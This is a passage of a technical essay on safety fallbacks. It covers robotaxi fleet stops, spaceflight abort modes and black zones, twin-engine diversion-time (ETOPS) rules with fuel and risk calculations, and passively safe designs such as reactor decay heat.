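The proposal applies the terminal safe set to route planning, since the car must know before it enters a stretch of road that an acceptable stop will be within reach. This requirement could rule out a long tunnel without a shoulder even if the car would almost always get through without trouble. It also needs a threshold for acceptable risk, which Kröger and Brettin deliberately leave open. They suggest that a car with a fault might drive a little further to a better stopping place. That would make more roads usable, but only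 for faults that leave the car able to drive.

### Fallbacks for a whole fleet

A rule about individual roads does not prevent the problem in the Waymo blackout, because a position that is acceptable for one stopped car may not be for fifty. Kröger and Brettin limit their analysis to private cars, but they warn that a road shoulder may be too small if several vehicles in a fleet need to stop. They also cite research on "concerted" maneuvers, in which several automated vehicles coordinate their stops.

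Adding more of the same equipment may not help, because a shared cause can disable all of it. Kröger and Brettin give an example from nuclear power, where engineers found that extra copies of a safety system could not make failure extremely unlikely and that they also needed different designs, such as different types of diesel generator for emergency power. The cars in a robotaxi fleet usually run the same software and may depend on the same mobile network and control room, so they are likely to stop for the same reason at the same time.

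A fleet operator can prepare by estimating how many cars the worst plausible event would stop and how quickly staff could clear them. In the hypothetical control room, the company could avoid the queue by having 30 workers available instead of 20. It could also take cars off the road at the first sign of a power cut, or reduce how often they send help requests.

After the blackout, Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it relaxes a check the company introduced as a precaution. Waymo therefore needs evidence that its cars judge dark intersections well enough without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence of this, although that total may include crossings a remote worker confirmed.

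## Abort modes in crewed spaceflight, from Mercury to Crew Dragon

Mission planners prepare several fallbacks for a crewed launch, called abort modes, each of which works during only one interval of the ascent. They need more than one because an escape that works on the launch pad may be useless two minutes later, and the crew cannot simply stop, as an automated car can for most of its trip.

Rockets fail often enough to justify abort systems. McGowan (2010), in *Launch Abort Systems Overview*, puts the historical reliability of launch vehicles at about 90%, and that of vehicles built to carry people at about 99%. If an escape system saves the crew in nine failures out of ten, the chance of losing a crew during a launch falls from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

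### Intervals that overlap

Suppose abort mode i can save the crew if a failure happens between times a(i) and b(i). The modes cover the whole ascent if the first is available from liftoff, the last remains available until orbit, and each becomes available by the time the previous one ends, meaning a(i+1) ≤ b(i). Some overlap is useful because the crew need time to recognize a failure and choose a response.

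The Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, had three main engines and could lose one at any point in the ascent. *Black Zones* (Hale, 2008) gives approximate times for the main abort modes. The Shuttle could return to its launch site if the engine failed in the first 4 minutes. From about 2½ minutes, it could land across the Atlantic, and from about 4½ minutes, it could continue to a lower orbit.

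These intervals overlap only while a runway across the Atlantic is usable. If storms closed every transatlantic runway, the option to return to the launch site would end half a minute before the lower orbit became possible, and an engine failure in that half minute would leave the crew with no runway. NASA therefore normally required acceptable weather at a transatlantic site before it launched from Florida.

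### What opens and closes an abort mode

Near the ground, a capsule needs enough height for its parachutes to open and enough distance to clear the fire. According to McGowan, a pad escape determines the total impulse required of the escape motor for Orion, NASA's lunar capsule, because the capsule must travel about 3,450 feet (1 km) to land in water. Drag, which is greatest near the speed of sound, determines the initial thrust required. The crew's tolerance for acceleration limits both.

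The first four Shuttle flights carried ejection seats, but several limits together left no time during ascent when the crew could use them safely. Hale explains that the Shuttle needed at least ten seconds of flight to get high enough for the parachutes to open. After about 90 seconds, air friction would have melted the faceplates of the crew's helmets. Between those times, anyone who ejected would have passed through the boosters' exhaust, so the seats were useful only for trouble during landing.

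Later in the ascent, the main danger is the fall back to Earth. A returning spacecraft normally enters the atmosphere at a shallow angle and slows down gradually. If its engines stop while it is climbing steeply, it falls steeply too, and meets dense air while it is still moving fast. For a capsule without lift, a standard approximation for the peak deceleration is

v² sin γ / (2eH),

where v is the entry speed, γ is the angle of descent below the horizontal and e is about 2.718. H, about 7 km, is the height over which air density changes by a factor of e. At 5 km/s, a descent at 5 degrees gives about 6 g, or six times the acceleration of gravity, and a descent at 15 degrees gives about 17 g.

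According to Hale, an engine shutdown in a black zone leads to a fall whose heat or loads would destroy the vehicle. Rockets that launch satellites have large black zones because the most efficient path climbs steeply before it levels out. A flatter path can remove most or all of these zones, but the rocket then carries less to orbit.

The landing site can also rule out an abort. An Apollo capsule that aborted just above the pad might have landed on the beach, although NASA had rated it only for water landings.

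### From Mercury to Soyuz

| Spacecraft | On the pad and in the lower atmosphere | Higher in the ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Escape rocket on a tower above the capsule | Small separation rockets, after engine shutdown |
| Gemini | Ejection seats, up to 15,000 ft (4.6 km) | Capsule separates after engine shutdown |
| Apollo | Tower (Mode I) | Splashdown in the Atlantic (Modes II and III) or on to orbit (Mode IV) |
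| Soyuz | Tower, up to 39 km | Motors on the nose shroud up to 110 km, then ordinary separation |
| Space Shuttle | Engine shutdown before the boosters light; nothing while they burn | Runway landing, lower orbit or, after 1986, bailout |
| Crew Dragon | Eight engines in the capsule | The same engines |
| Starliner | Four engines in the service module | The service module's engines |
| Orion | Tower | The service module's engines |

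Mercury was the first American crewed spacecraft. Sensors monitored its launch rocket for faults such as a loss of tank pressure or electrical power, and could fire the escape rocket automatically. The astronaut and ground controllers could also start an abort. The spacecraft dropped its escape tower to save weight once the tower was no longer useful.

This arrangement works only if the control system correctly identifies the phase of flight. In an uncrewed test in November 1960, a Mercury rocket rose about four inches, shut down and settled back on the pad. The shutdown triggered the sequence for the normal end of the climb, which jettisoned the escape tower and left the capsule on a fuelled rocket with no means of escape.

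Gemini's ejection seats had to carry the astronauts about 800 feet (240 m) from an exploding rocket, far enough to keep the fireball away from their nylon parachutes. The crew fired the seats by hand. In December 1965, the engines of Gemini 6A shut down just after ignition, but the mission clock had started as if the rocket had lifted off. Wally Schirra, the commander, felt no movement and did not eject. Three days later the same rocket took the crew to orbit. Higher in the ascent, a Gemini crew depended on being able to shut the rocket down because the capsule's thrusters, according to Hale, were too weak to pull away from a second stage that was still firing.

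Apollo crews used numbered abort modes, and controllers announced each change by radio. Mode I used the launch escape tower and had three variants, because the capsule had to turn its blunt end forward before its parachutes opened. Near the ground, a small motor pushed the capsule out over the sea. Higher up, two small wings at the top of the tower turned the capsule around, and in very thin air the capsule's own thrusters did this. After the crew dropped the tower, Mode II was a direct splashdown in the Atlantic. In Mode III, the spacecraft fired its main engine against the direction of flight to come down short of Africa. NASA's *Operational Abort Plan for Apollo 10 (Mission F)* (1969) groups these three modes as suborbital aborts. In Mode IV, the main engine took the crew into orbit.

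An unnecessary abort would also have been dangerous, so Apollo astronauts needed two separate cues before starting one manually, according to McGowan. These cues could include a warning from the detection system, a call from the ground, or the feel of the flight.

No American crew has used a launch escape system. Soyuz crews have had three launch aborts, each in a different part of the ascent.

The lowest abort took place on the pad, on 26 September 1983. Ninety seconds before liftoff, a valve failed and spilled fuel, which ignited. According to McGowan, the flames burned through the wiring of the automatic abort system, and the cosmonauts tried to fire the escape rocket manually but failed. The escape rocket still worked, and controllers finally triggered it ten seconds after the flames appeared, when the launch vehicle was leaning 20 degrees. The escape tower pulled Vladimir Titov and Gennadi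 Strekalov away at 14 to 17 g, and they landed about 4 km from the pad just over five minutes later.

About two minutes after Soyuz MS-10 launched on 11 October 2018, one of the rocket's four side boosters failed to separate cleanly and struck the central stage. The rocket had dropped its escape tower only seconds earlier, so motors on the nose shroud pulled Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague clear. Their capsule coasted up to 93 km, and they landed unharmed less than 20 minutes after liftoff, having experienced about 6.7 g. The overlapping intervals of the two escape systems saved the crew, because a spacecraft with only a tower would have had no escape motors left.

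The highest abort came on 5 April 1975, when Vasili Lazarev and Oleg Makarov were more than halfway to orbit. The second stage of their rocket failed to detach before the third stage fired. Hale says that a normal Soyuz re-entry involves about 5 g, but the crew endured up to 21 g. The attached stage had swung the vehicle off course and made its fall steeper, so the abort was much harsher than a clean one from the same point would have been. Both men survived. Planners had calculated the abort mode for an engine that stopped, but the real failure left the spacecraft in a worse state.

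### Intact aborts on the Space Shuttle

The Shuttle had no escape tower. Instead, NASA planned to save the crew by landing the entire orbiter on a runway, as an airliner lands after an engine failure. NASA called an abort "intact" if the orbiter returned to a runway or reached a usable orbit.

The Shuttle's main engines started about 6.6 seconds before its two solid-fuel boosters. If the computers detected a fault in that time, they shut the engines down and the Shuttle stayed on the pad. *Space Shuttle Abort Modes* (Whitman, 2006) reports that this happened five times between 1984 and 1994. Nobody could shut down the boosters once they were lit, so the Shuttle was then committed to launch, and the crew could not begin any intact abort for about the next two minutes.

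If a Shuttle engine failed at liftoff, the crew had to wait for the boosters to burn out before starting a return to the launch site. They would keep flying away from Florida to use up propellant, then turn the Shuttle, with its external fuel tank still attached, to face the way it had come. It would fly backwards until the engines had cancelled its speed and begun to push it home. *A Dynamic Risk Model for Evaluation of Space Shuttle Abort Scenarios*, by Henderson, Maggio and colleagues, describes a rapid nose-down maneuver near the end, from about 30 degrees above the oncoming air to 2 degrees below it, to let the tank separate safely. The orbiter would then glide to the runway, landing about 25 minutes after liftoff.

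No crew ever flew the Shuttle's return-to-launch-site abort. Before the first Shuttle flight in 1981, someone proposed testing it, and the commander, John Young, replied that it would take "continuous miracles interspersed by Acts of God". According to Hale, the Shuttle climbed higher than planned on that flight because of an error in the predicted trajectory, and the abort, which was in the flight plan as a fallback, would probably have failed. By 2008, after years of improvements, Hale thought the maneuver would most likely work.

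In a transatlantic landing, the Shuttle continued forward and glided to a runway in Europe or Africa. In an abort once around, it circled the Earth and landed on a runway in the United States within two hours. An abort to orbit left it in a lower orbit, where it could stay for days.

The preferred abort mode depended on what had failed. After a loss of engine power, the crew can wait in low orbit, and *ATO/AOA/TAL Training Manual* (McMullen, 1995) ranks an abort to orbit highest, followed by a transatlantic landing and then a return to the launch site. For a cabin leak or a cooling system failure, a return to the launch site comes first because it gets the crew to the ground soonest.

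Controllers called out the limits of each mode by radio. "Negative return" meant that the Shuttle was flying away too fast to get back to Florida. The crew also carried a card listing the limits as speeds, in case they lost contact. On McMullen's example card, a transatlantic landing becomes possible at 5,500 feet per second (1.7 km/s), and a return to the launch site remains possible until 8,200 feet per second (2.5 km/s). The card assumed normal performance. If a throttle stuck, only a program on the ground could recalculate the limits, so a crew that had also lost contact would have had only the card, whose limits were no longer reliable.

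Shuttle crews made only one intact abort after liftoff, on mission 51-F on 29 July 1985. Whitman reports that faulty sensors shut down one of Challenger's engines 5 minutes and 45 seconds into the flight. The crew selected an abort to orbit, reached 140 nautical miles (260 km) instead of the planned 190 (350 km), and completed the mission.

Sensors on a second engine also began to give false readings, and a flight controller had the crew block its automatic shutdown. If that engine had stopped within about 69 seconds of the first engine, Challenger could not have crossed the Atlantic and would have come down in the ocean, with no way for the crew to bail out.

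### Black zones before and after Challenger

The loss of a second engine usually required a contingency abort, which was meant to save the crew even if the orbiter was destroyed. NASA's *Contingency Abort Training Manual* (January 1986) contains procedures for keeping the orbiter in one piece until the crew could attempt a landing at sea. The crew had to fly the entire abort by hand.

After a booster failed, Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also examined the abort modes and found no evidence that a crew would survive a landing in water. Studies suggested that the impact would tear the crew cabin from its supports, and that cargo could break loose and hit it from behind. The contingency procedures therefore ended in a water landing that was probably fatal.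 In planning terms, the shuttle had a backup maneuver that did not end in a terminal safe set.

According to NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the shuttle's original design requirements covered the loss of only one engine, so contingency aborts had never been formally certified. Simulator crews had worked out the procedures, but nobody had fully checked whether the orbiter's structure could withstand them.

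NASA then fitted the orbiter with a hatch that the crew could blow off and a curved pole that guided them below the left wing, so that they could parachute out while the orbiter glided. It also strengthened some of the points that attached the orbiter to its tank and automated maneuvers that crews had flown by hand. For many flights, it added emergency runways in Bermuda and along the east coast of North America. In *Continuous Improvements to East Coast Abort Landings for Space Shuttle Aborts*, Butler (2003) credits automation, new landing sites and different ascent paths with enlarging the regions from which the orbiter could reach such a runway.

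By 2007, a Shuttle crew could generally survive the loss of two engines by landing or bailing out, according to *Contingency Aborts 21007/31007* (2007), a training handout from United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran Shuttle operations. Hale was more cautious, warning that many attempts to reach the east coast on one engine would still overheat or overload the orbiter.

The handout lists five black zones for the loss of all three engines. One covered most or all of the boosters' burn, because the loads could break the points attaching the boosters and the orbiter to the tank. Another ran from about 8,000 to 13,000 feet per second (2.4 to 4 km/s), where the Shuttle was high and fast enough for a violent fall but too slow to enter the atmosphere at a shallow angle. The other three came during a return to the launch site: around the turn, around the moment the Shuttle stopped moving away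 from Florida, and late in the flight back.

The edges of these zones were uncertain. The handout treats the orbiter as lost above 4.2 g or an equivalent airspeed (a measure of air pressure on the vehicle) of 470 knots. Engineers had certified the flight controls only to 333 knots and estimated the 470-knot limit by analysis. A heavier orbiter, or one with its weight further back, could have wider zones. The guidance software did not account for the zones and always flew the best maneuver available.

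Some gaps remained because the Shuttle's basic layout made them hard to remove. The Commission reported that separating the orbiter normally took 18 seconds. A faster sequence took about 3 seconds, but if the crew used it while the boosters were firing, the orbiter would catch on its rear attachments and pitch violently. Stopping the boosters first would have jolted the vehicle so hard that early designers estimated it would need 19,600 pounds (8,900 kg) of extra structure. A separable crew cabin would have added even more weight and reduced the cargo the Shuttle could carry.

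NASA could also have flown a flatter path. Hale says that it did so on the first flight after Challenger, then returned to the standard path because the safer one reduced the payload too much. It accepted the remaining risk partly because a triple engine failure was very unlikely. The flight record supported that reasoning, since only one main engine shut down in flight in 135 launches. NASA had used the same reasoning for the boosters. A 1982 letter from the director of its Johnson Space Center called the booster failures that would require an escape either "very remote" or a matter of structural strength, but the Commission concluded that they were neither.

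### Crew Dragon, Starliner and Orion

The newer American spacecraft are capsules with escape engines. Crew Dragon, built by SpaceX, has eight engines in the capsule walls, each with a thrust of 71 kN. The capsule keeps them all the way to orbit, so the crew never have to switch from one escape system to another during the ascent. Late in the ascent, the engines can also carry the capsule to a lower orbit.

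SpaceX tested this system at two points in the ascent. In May 2015, an uncrewed capsule fired its engines on the ground in Florida, rose about 1.2 km and came down by parachute in the Atlantic less than two minutes later. On 19 January 2020, another capsule escaped from a rocket in flight about a minute and a half after launch, near the point of greatest air loads. The rocket broke up behind it, and the capsule coasted up to 42 km and splashed down just under nine minutes after liftoff. McGowan identifies these test conditions as the hardest for an escape motor. For the rest of the ascent, SpaceX had to rely on analysis.

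Escape systems can also cause accidents. In April 2019, between the two tests, a Crew Dragon exploded on a test stand just before its escape engines were due to fire, because propellant had leaked into the wrong part of the plumbing. Nobody was hurt. In December 1966, after engineers called off the launch of an uncrewed Soyuz, its escape tower fired while workers were near the pad. The spacecraft's gyroscopes had registered the Earth's rotation as a tilt of the rocket. The rocket caught fire and exploded, killing at least one person.

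Boeing's Starliner has four escape engines in the service module beneath the capsule. Its Atlas V rocket uses a second stage with two engines, which lets it fly a flatter path that avoids the black zones of a satellite launch. In an abort test from the ground in November 2019, one of three parachutes failed to open because of a rigging mistake, but the other two were enough for a safe landing.

Like Apollo, Orion has an escape tower. McGowan gives the timing of its first pad test, in 2010. The escape motor burned for about six and a half seconds. A steering motor began to turn the capsule around at 10 seconds and finished at 16, the tower separated at 21, and the capsule landed under parachutes at 97. Orion's rocket has two large solid-fuel boosters derived from the Shuttle's. As on the Shuttle, the crew cannot shut them down, but Orion's crew can escape from them.

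### A way home from orbit

A spacecraft can coast in orbit for months, but the crew are safe only while they have air and power and the hull is sound. Their fallback is a vehicle that can take them home, with a seat for each person. A crew may lose this fallback without noticing. In January 2003, foam damaged the wing of the Shuttle Columbia during launch. Its seven astronauts spent 16 days in orbit without knowing that the Shuttle could not survive re-entry, and all of them died on the way down.

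Afterwards, NASA had crews inspect the heat shield in orbit, and planned to shelter them on the International Space Station if they found serious damage. The crew of the last Hubble repair mission, in 2009, could not reach the station, so NASA kept a second Shuttle ready on another launch pad to rescue them.

The station's crews depend on the capsules docked to it to get home. In December 2022, one of these, Soyuz MS-22, lost its coolant, probably after a tiny meteoroid hit its radiator. Engineers feared that the cabin would overheat during descent with three people inside. Russia sent an empty replacement, which arrived about ten weeks after the leak. In the meantime, the crew moved American astronaut Frank Rubio's seat liner into a docked Crew Dragon. In an emergency, Rubio would have a better way home, and the damaged Soyuz would stay cooler with only two people aboard. This partial fix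 was possible only because a different type of spacecraft happened to be docked at the station.

How much risk is acceptable in a return vehicle depends on the alternative. In June 2024, Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station, and several thrusters failed on the way. NASA still allowed them to use it as a lifeboat, because a risky descent would be better than staying on a burning or leaking station. For an ordinary return, they could wait for a safer vehicle, so NASA brought Starliner down empty in September, and it landed without trouble. For about three weeks after it left, the two astronauts' emergency plan was to ride on improvised seating in a Dragon built for four. Another Dragon then arrived with two free seats, and they went home in it in March 2025.

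China's Tiangong station had a larger gap in return capability in November 2025. The Shenzhou-20 crew were about to leave when they found small cracks in a window of their capsule, probably from space debris. Three new astronauts had just arrived in Shenzhou-21, so six people had one sound capsule with three seats. On 14 November, the Shenzhou-20 crew went home in Shenzhou-21. The three who stayed had only the damaged capsule until an uncrewed Shenzhou-22 arrived on 25 November.

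Until then, three people had lacked a seat in a sound spacecraft for about 20 days, regardless of which crew used Shenzhou-21. Bringing one crew down halved the number of people who might need rescue, but for the last 11 days nobody on board had a reliable way home. The gap was this short because China keeps a spare spacecraft and rocket on standby during each mission.

When one crew member has to return early, the others who depend on the same vehicle must also return. In January 2026, one of the four members of NASA's Crew-11 had a medical problem on the International Space Station. All four had come up in the same Dragon, and sending it down with only the patient would have left the others without seats home, so NASA brought the whole crew back several weeks early.

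Beyond low orbit, no rescue craft can arrive in time to help. When Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, they first spent about a day in a high Earth orbit, testing Orion's life support while they could still return quickly. After these tests, Orion fired its engine for the Moon, on a path that would bring it back to Earth without another major burn, though the return would now take days.

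## Diversion-time rules for twin-engine aircraft

At every point of its planned route, a twin-engine airliner must by law be close enough to an adequate airport to reach it within a set time on one engine. An adequate airport is one where the aircraft can land safely and whose services meet the rules. The requirement covers the whole route because an engine can fail at any moment.

The basic limit is 60 minutes, and an airline needs special approval to go further. Airlines call the rules for these longer flights ETOPS, which first stood for "extended twin-engine operations" and now means "extended operations". The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has used the name "extended diversion time operations" (EDTO) since 2012.

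Regulators convert the time limit to a distance using the aircraft's one-engine cruising speed in still air. At 400 knots (740 km/h), a limit of 120 minutes allows 800 nautical miles and a limit of 180 minutes allows 1,200. Suppose a route runs straight between two airports 2,000 nautical miles apart, with no others nearby. The middle 400 nautical miles are too far from either airport under the 120-minute limit, but the 180-minute limit covers the whole route, so the aircraft can fly it directly.

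### From 60 minutes to several hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces its diversion-time rule to 1936, when airlines flying twin piston-engine aircraft had to show that there were landing fields at least every 100 miles. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) dates the 60-minute limit for aircraft with two or three engines to 1953 and the exemption for three-engine aircraft to 1964. Jet engines proved much more reliable than piston engines, and airlines asked for longer limits. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) covers the later changes.

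| Year | Longest diversion | Evidence normally required |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes, in the Caribbean | Safety review of the area, aircraft and airline |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | 250,000 engine-hours by that type worldwide, and a year's experience by the airline |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | At most 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and a year of 120-minute operations |
| 2000 | 207 minutes, in the North Pacific | Existing 180-minute approval, for use only when the usual airports are unavailable |
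| 2007 | 240 minutes or more, in certain areas | At most 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and aircraft systems certified for the longer diversion |

Each extension needs two approvals, one for the aircraft-engine combination and one for the airline. In 1985, the FAA had no numerical standard for engine reliability. It examined the causes of past shutdowns and required manufacturers to correct them. The 1988 guidance added the shutdown rates. A type can still qualify for 120 minutes with a rate of up to 0.05 if the manufacturer lists corrections that would lower it to 0.02. A copy of the regulations on the CustomsMobile website, checked in September 2026, contains the same limits.

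Boeing obtained approval for the 777 before the aircraft had any service record. The company had to show that it had removed the design faults that had caused earlier engine shutdowns, and special conditions issued in 1994 required a test aircraft to complete 1,000 flight cycles, according to a proposal to revise them (FAA, 2003). Airlines can also shorten the required year of experience by demonstrating equivalent procedures.

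Under current US rules, airlines should plan to stay within 180 minutes of a diversion airport whenever possible. Longer limits apply only in particular regions, partly because the FAA doesn't want to give governments a reason to close remote airports. Approval beyond 240 minutes covers individual pairs of cities and requires two years of experience, including one year at the 240-minute limit.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also requires ETOPS approval for large twins that fly more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport. In 2014, it certified the Airbus A350 for diversions of up to 370 minutes. Under ICAO's standards, each country sets the time beyond which an airline needs approval. The standards also cover aircraft with more than two engines.

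Regulators disagreed about how reliable the engines had to be for diversions over 180 minutes. EASA's predecessor, the Joint Aviation Authorities, favoured a limit that tightened from 0.014 shutdowns per 1,000 hours for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one. The FAA chose 0.01 for all these diversions, so that other systems, such as fire suppression, would determine the maximum diversion time.

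### What keeps the diversion possible

An airport within range is useful only if the aircraft can reach it and land. The FAA calls its approach "preclude and protect", meaning airlines should prevent diversions and ensure that any diversion succeeds.

To help prevent engine shutdowns, each airline tracks its shutdown rate over the previous 12 months and must investigate if the rate exceeds a limit, which is 0.03 per 1,000 engine-hours for most 180-minute operations. The rate is a poor guide for small fleets. Ten twins that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014, nearly half the limit. The FAA therefore does not withdraw an approval because of the rate alone.

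Airlines must also avoid doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit, since a mechanic could make the same mistake twice. If they cannot avoid it, they must use separate technicians or have a second qualified person supervise directly, and then check the work before the aircraft enters the remote part of its route. This check is as important as using separate technicians, who may still install the same faulty part.

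Before departure, the airline names the alternate airports the flight could use. The forecast weather at each must be better than the landing minimum throughout the period when the aircraft might arrive. If an airport has only one basic landing aid, the forecast cloud base must be 400 feet higher than the minimum and the visibility a mile greater, in case the weather gets worse after takeoff. The crew check the alternates again before passing the entry point, where the flight first goes beyond the ordinary limit.

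Between two alternates there is an equal-time point, from which the aircraft would take equally long to reach either. If the airports are D apart on the route, and the aircraft's speed over the ground would be b going back and c continuing, this point is at a distance

D × b / (b + c)

from the first airport. In the example, with no wind, it is 1,000 nautical miles out. A 50-knot headwind changes the speeds to 450 knots going back and 350 knots continuing, which moves the point to 1,125 miles. From there, either airport is 2.5 hours away. Before this point, turning back is quicker, and after it, continuing is.

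The equal-time point is often the worst place for an emergency, so airlines use it to calculate fuel. The aircraft must carry enough to reach an alternate from the most critical point in whichever of these cases needs most:

- The cabin loses pressure, and the aircraft descends to an altitude where people can breathe.
- The cabin loses pressure and an engine fails at the same time.
- An engine fails, and the aircraft descends only as far as it must.

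Loss of cabin pressure increases the fuel needed because the aircraft must descend, and jet engines use much more fuel per mile at low altitude. The airline then adds fuel for 15 minutes of holding, an approach and a landing, with allowances for ice, errors in the wind forecast and worn engines.

Cargo fire suppression must last 15 minutes longer than the planned diversion, so a 180-minute diversion needs at least 195 minutes of protection. For limits up to 180 minutes, the calculation assumes still air. Flying 1,200 nautical miles on one engine into a 50-knot headwind would take 206 minutes, which is longer than the protection lasts. But a cargo fire would seldom coincide with an engine failure, and an aircraft flying at 480 knots on both engines would cover the same distance into the same headwind in 167 minutes. Beyond 180 minutes, the calculation must include the wind.

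### The chance of losing both engines

Suppose each engine shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours on average, and a seven-hour flight could face a three-hour diversion. If the failures are independent, the calculation has three steps:

1. The two engines run for 14 engine-hours in total. The chance that one of them shuts down is 14 × 0.00002 = 0.00028, or about 1 in 3,600 flights.
2. The other engine must then run for three hours. The chance that it shuts down in that time is 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000.
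3. Multiplying these gives 0.0000000168, or about 1.7 in 100 million flights.

At 1,000 such flights a day, this would happen about once in 160 years. This estimate overstates the risk because most of the route is less than three hours from an airport, but it also leaves out the extra strain on the remaining engine, which raises the risk.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) used similar reasoning to justify longer diversions. It represents the risk of two independent failures as the product of the route length, the average distance to an alternate airport, and the square of the engine shutdown rate. If the shutdown rate halves, the average distance can quadruple with no change in this risk. The FAA concluded that at 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, independent failures no longer justified a limit on diversion time.

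Losing both engines is much more likely if one cause can stop both. If 1 shutdown in 1,000 has such a cause, the chance of losing both engines this way is 0.00028 × 0.001, or 28 in 100 million flights, about 17 times the figure for independent failures. Halving the shutdown rate would only halve this risk. The trade newsletter Defense Daily made a similar comparison in 2003, although its figure for shared causes is 100 times higher than its stated assumption implies. In its proposal, the FAA calls shared causes, failures that trigger further failures, and fuel exhaustion the biggest threats to long-range flights.

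### Eastern 855

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) describes an Eastern Air Lines flight that left Miami for Nassau on 5 May 1983 with 172 people on board. Mechanics had fitted a part to each of the L-1011's three engines without the rubber rings that sealed in the oil.

Nineteen minutes after takeoff, a warning light showed low oil pressure in one engine. The crew shut that engine down and turned back to Miami because the weather at Nassau, about 50 miles away, was getting worse. Soon the gauges showed no oil in any engine. The crew told controllers that the chance of all three engines running out of oil was "almost nil", so the gauges were probably faulty. Then the other two engines failed, five minutes apart.

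The aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 feet while the crew prepared to land in the sea. On the third attempt, they restarted the engine they had shut down first, which still had some oil, and landed safely in Miami. They had judged the odds as if the three engines were independent, so they were slow to recognize the real problem. Because the same error had been made on all three engines, having a third gave no protection against it.

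The NTSB (1984) noted in a recommendation letter that Eastern had already had 12 oil-loss incidents on this type of engine in under two years. In three of them, a mechanic had left out all the seals on the same part, and the crew had shut down one engine. A shutdown rate would have counted each of these three as a single failure, without showing that the same maintenance error could affect every engine on one aircraft.

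### Air Transat 236

On 24 August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 was flying from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people on board. According to Transat, the airline's parent company, the plane had left with 47.9 tonnes of fuel, 5.5 tonnes more than the rules required. But mechanics had installed a mismatched hydraulic pump when they replaced the right engine. According to Albright's *Case Study Air Transat 236*, this made a hydraulic line rub against a fuel line until the fuel line leaked.

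The leak began nearly four hours into the flight, and the crew only decided to divert 67 minutes later, according to the FAA's *Airbus A330-243*. They first noticed unusual oil readings, then a fuel imbalance between the wings. To correct the imbalance, they opened a valve that let fuel from the left wing reach the right engine, where it leaked away too. They did not consult the checklist, which would have warned them about a possible leak. But FlightGlobal's *Praise and blame from accident investigators for crew* reports that investigators also criticized the cockpit displays, because none of the fuel messages conveyed urgency.

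GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), the Portuguese investigators' report, describes a twin-engine aircraft whose right engine stopped 150 nautical miles from Lajes, in the Azores. The left engine stopped 13 minutes later, when the aircraft was 65 nautical miles from the airport at about 34,500 feet. The aircraft glided for 19 minutes and landed. Sixteen passengers and two cabin crew were injured in the evacuation.

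The diversion airport was open and the weather was good, but the fuel plan failed because it did not allow for a leak. An airliner can glide roughly 100 nautical miles from cruising altitude, so if both engines had stopped near the 180-minute limit, the aircraft would have come down in the ocean. The 2007 rule therefore requires a warning while there is still enough fuel to divert. However, it exempts existing twin-engine types approved for 180 minutes or less, which included the A330.

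### Results and objections

ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, engine shutdown rates fell to 0.01 per 1,000 hours or lower, half the level the FAA once thought was the best achievable. The FAA gives much of the credit to the ETOPS design and maintenance requirements. Engines would probably have improved anyway, but manufacturers had a strong reason to correct recurring faults because their customers could lose a route if the shutdown rate was high.

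The rule also exposed a gap in the requirements for larger aircraft, which had to carry enough oxygen for the descent after a loss of cabin pressure but not enough fuel to reach an airport afterwards. Boeing studied a modern four-engine airliner on a 16-hour flight with normal fuel reserves. It found that if the aircraft lost cabin pressure between about 7¼ and 12½ hours after takeoff, it could not reach either its origin or its destination at 10,000 feet. Since 2007, the FAA has required fuel for such a diversion, and it applies most ETOPS rules to passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

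Critics of the longer limits joked that ETOPS stood for "engines turning or passengers swimming". The US pilots' union was wary of them in the 1980s and sceptical of the 207-minute extension in 2000, which it supported only after obtaining stricter requirements and a promise to review the rules for all long-range aircraft. By 2003, Bob Reich, who led the union's work on ETOPS, considered the flights safe and reliable. In *The Future of ETOPS*, Reich (2003) credits measurable standards and experience for this, though he had helped to write the rules.

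Defense Daily raised the concern that crews might leave a failing engine idling because an idle engine does not count as a shutdown. The FAA's 2007 definition of a shutdown does exclude engines that lose thrust but keep running. Airlines must report these events separately within 96 hours, but the main measure of reliability omits them. The newsletter also doubted that captains would cancel a flight because of poor weather at an alternate airport when the destination was clear.

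Fire was a more serious objection. Smoke or fire in the cabin can destroy an aircraft within tens of minutes, and the required suppression system protects only the cargo hold. An airport three hours away is too far to serve as a fallback for a cabin fire, and even the original 60-minute limit may be too long.

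## Designs that stay safe with no action at all

A diversion needs a working engine, and a car's emergency stop needs working brakes. Many fallbacks also need sensors, and a person or program to decide when to act. If the event that ends the nominal plan also disables one of these, the fallback fails too. A passively safe design avoids this dependence because it needs no action, power or decision.

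Let f(x, 0) be the next state if the system in state x takes no action. A set P inside the safe set is passively safe if f(x, 0) is in P for every x in P. This is stricter than control invariance. A moving car with just enough room to brake is in a control invariant set, but it stays there only if it brakes.

### Decay heat

Nuclear reactors are the best-studied case because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Control rods absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of split atoms remain radioactive and release heat, called decay heat. Touran (2011) puts this at 6 to 7% of full power immediately after shutdown. According to *Decay Heat*, a US training text, a reactor that was running at 1,000 MW still produces about 70 MW at first, 20 MW after an hour and 10 MW after a day. Even 10 MW boils away about 16 tonnes of water an hour, so an ordinary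 reactor needs working pumps long after shutdown.

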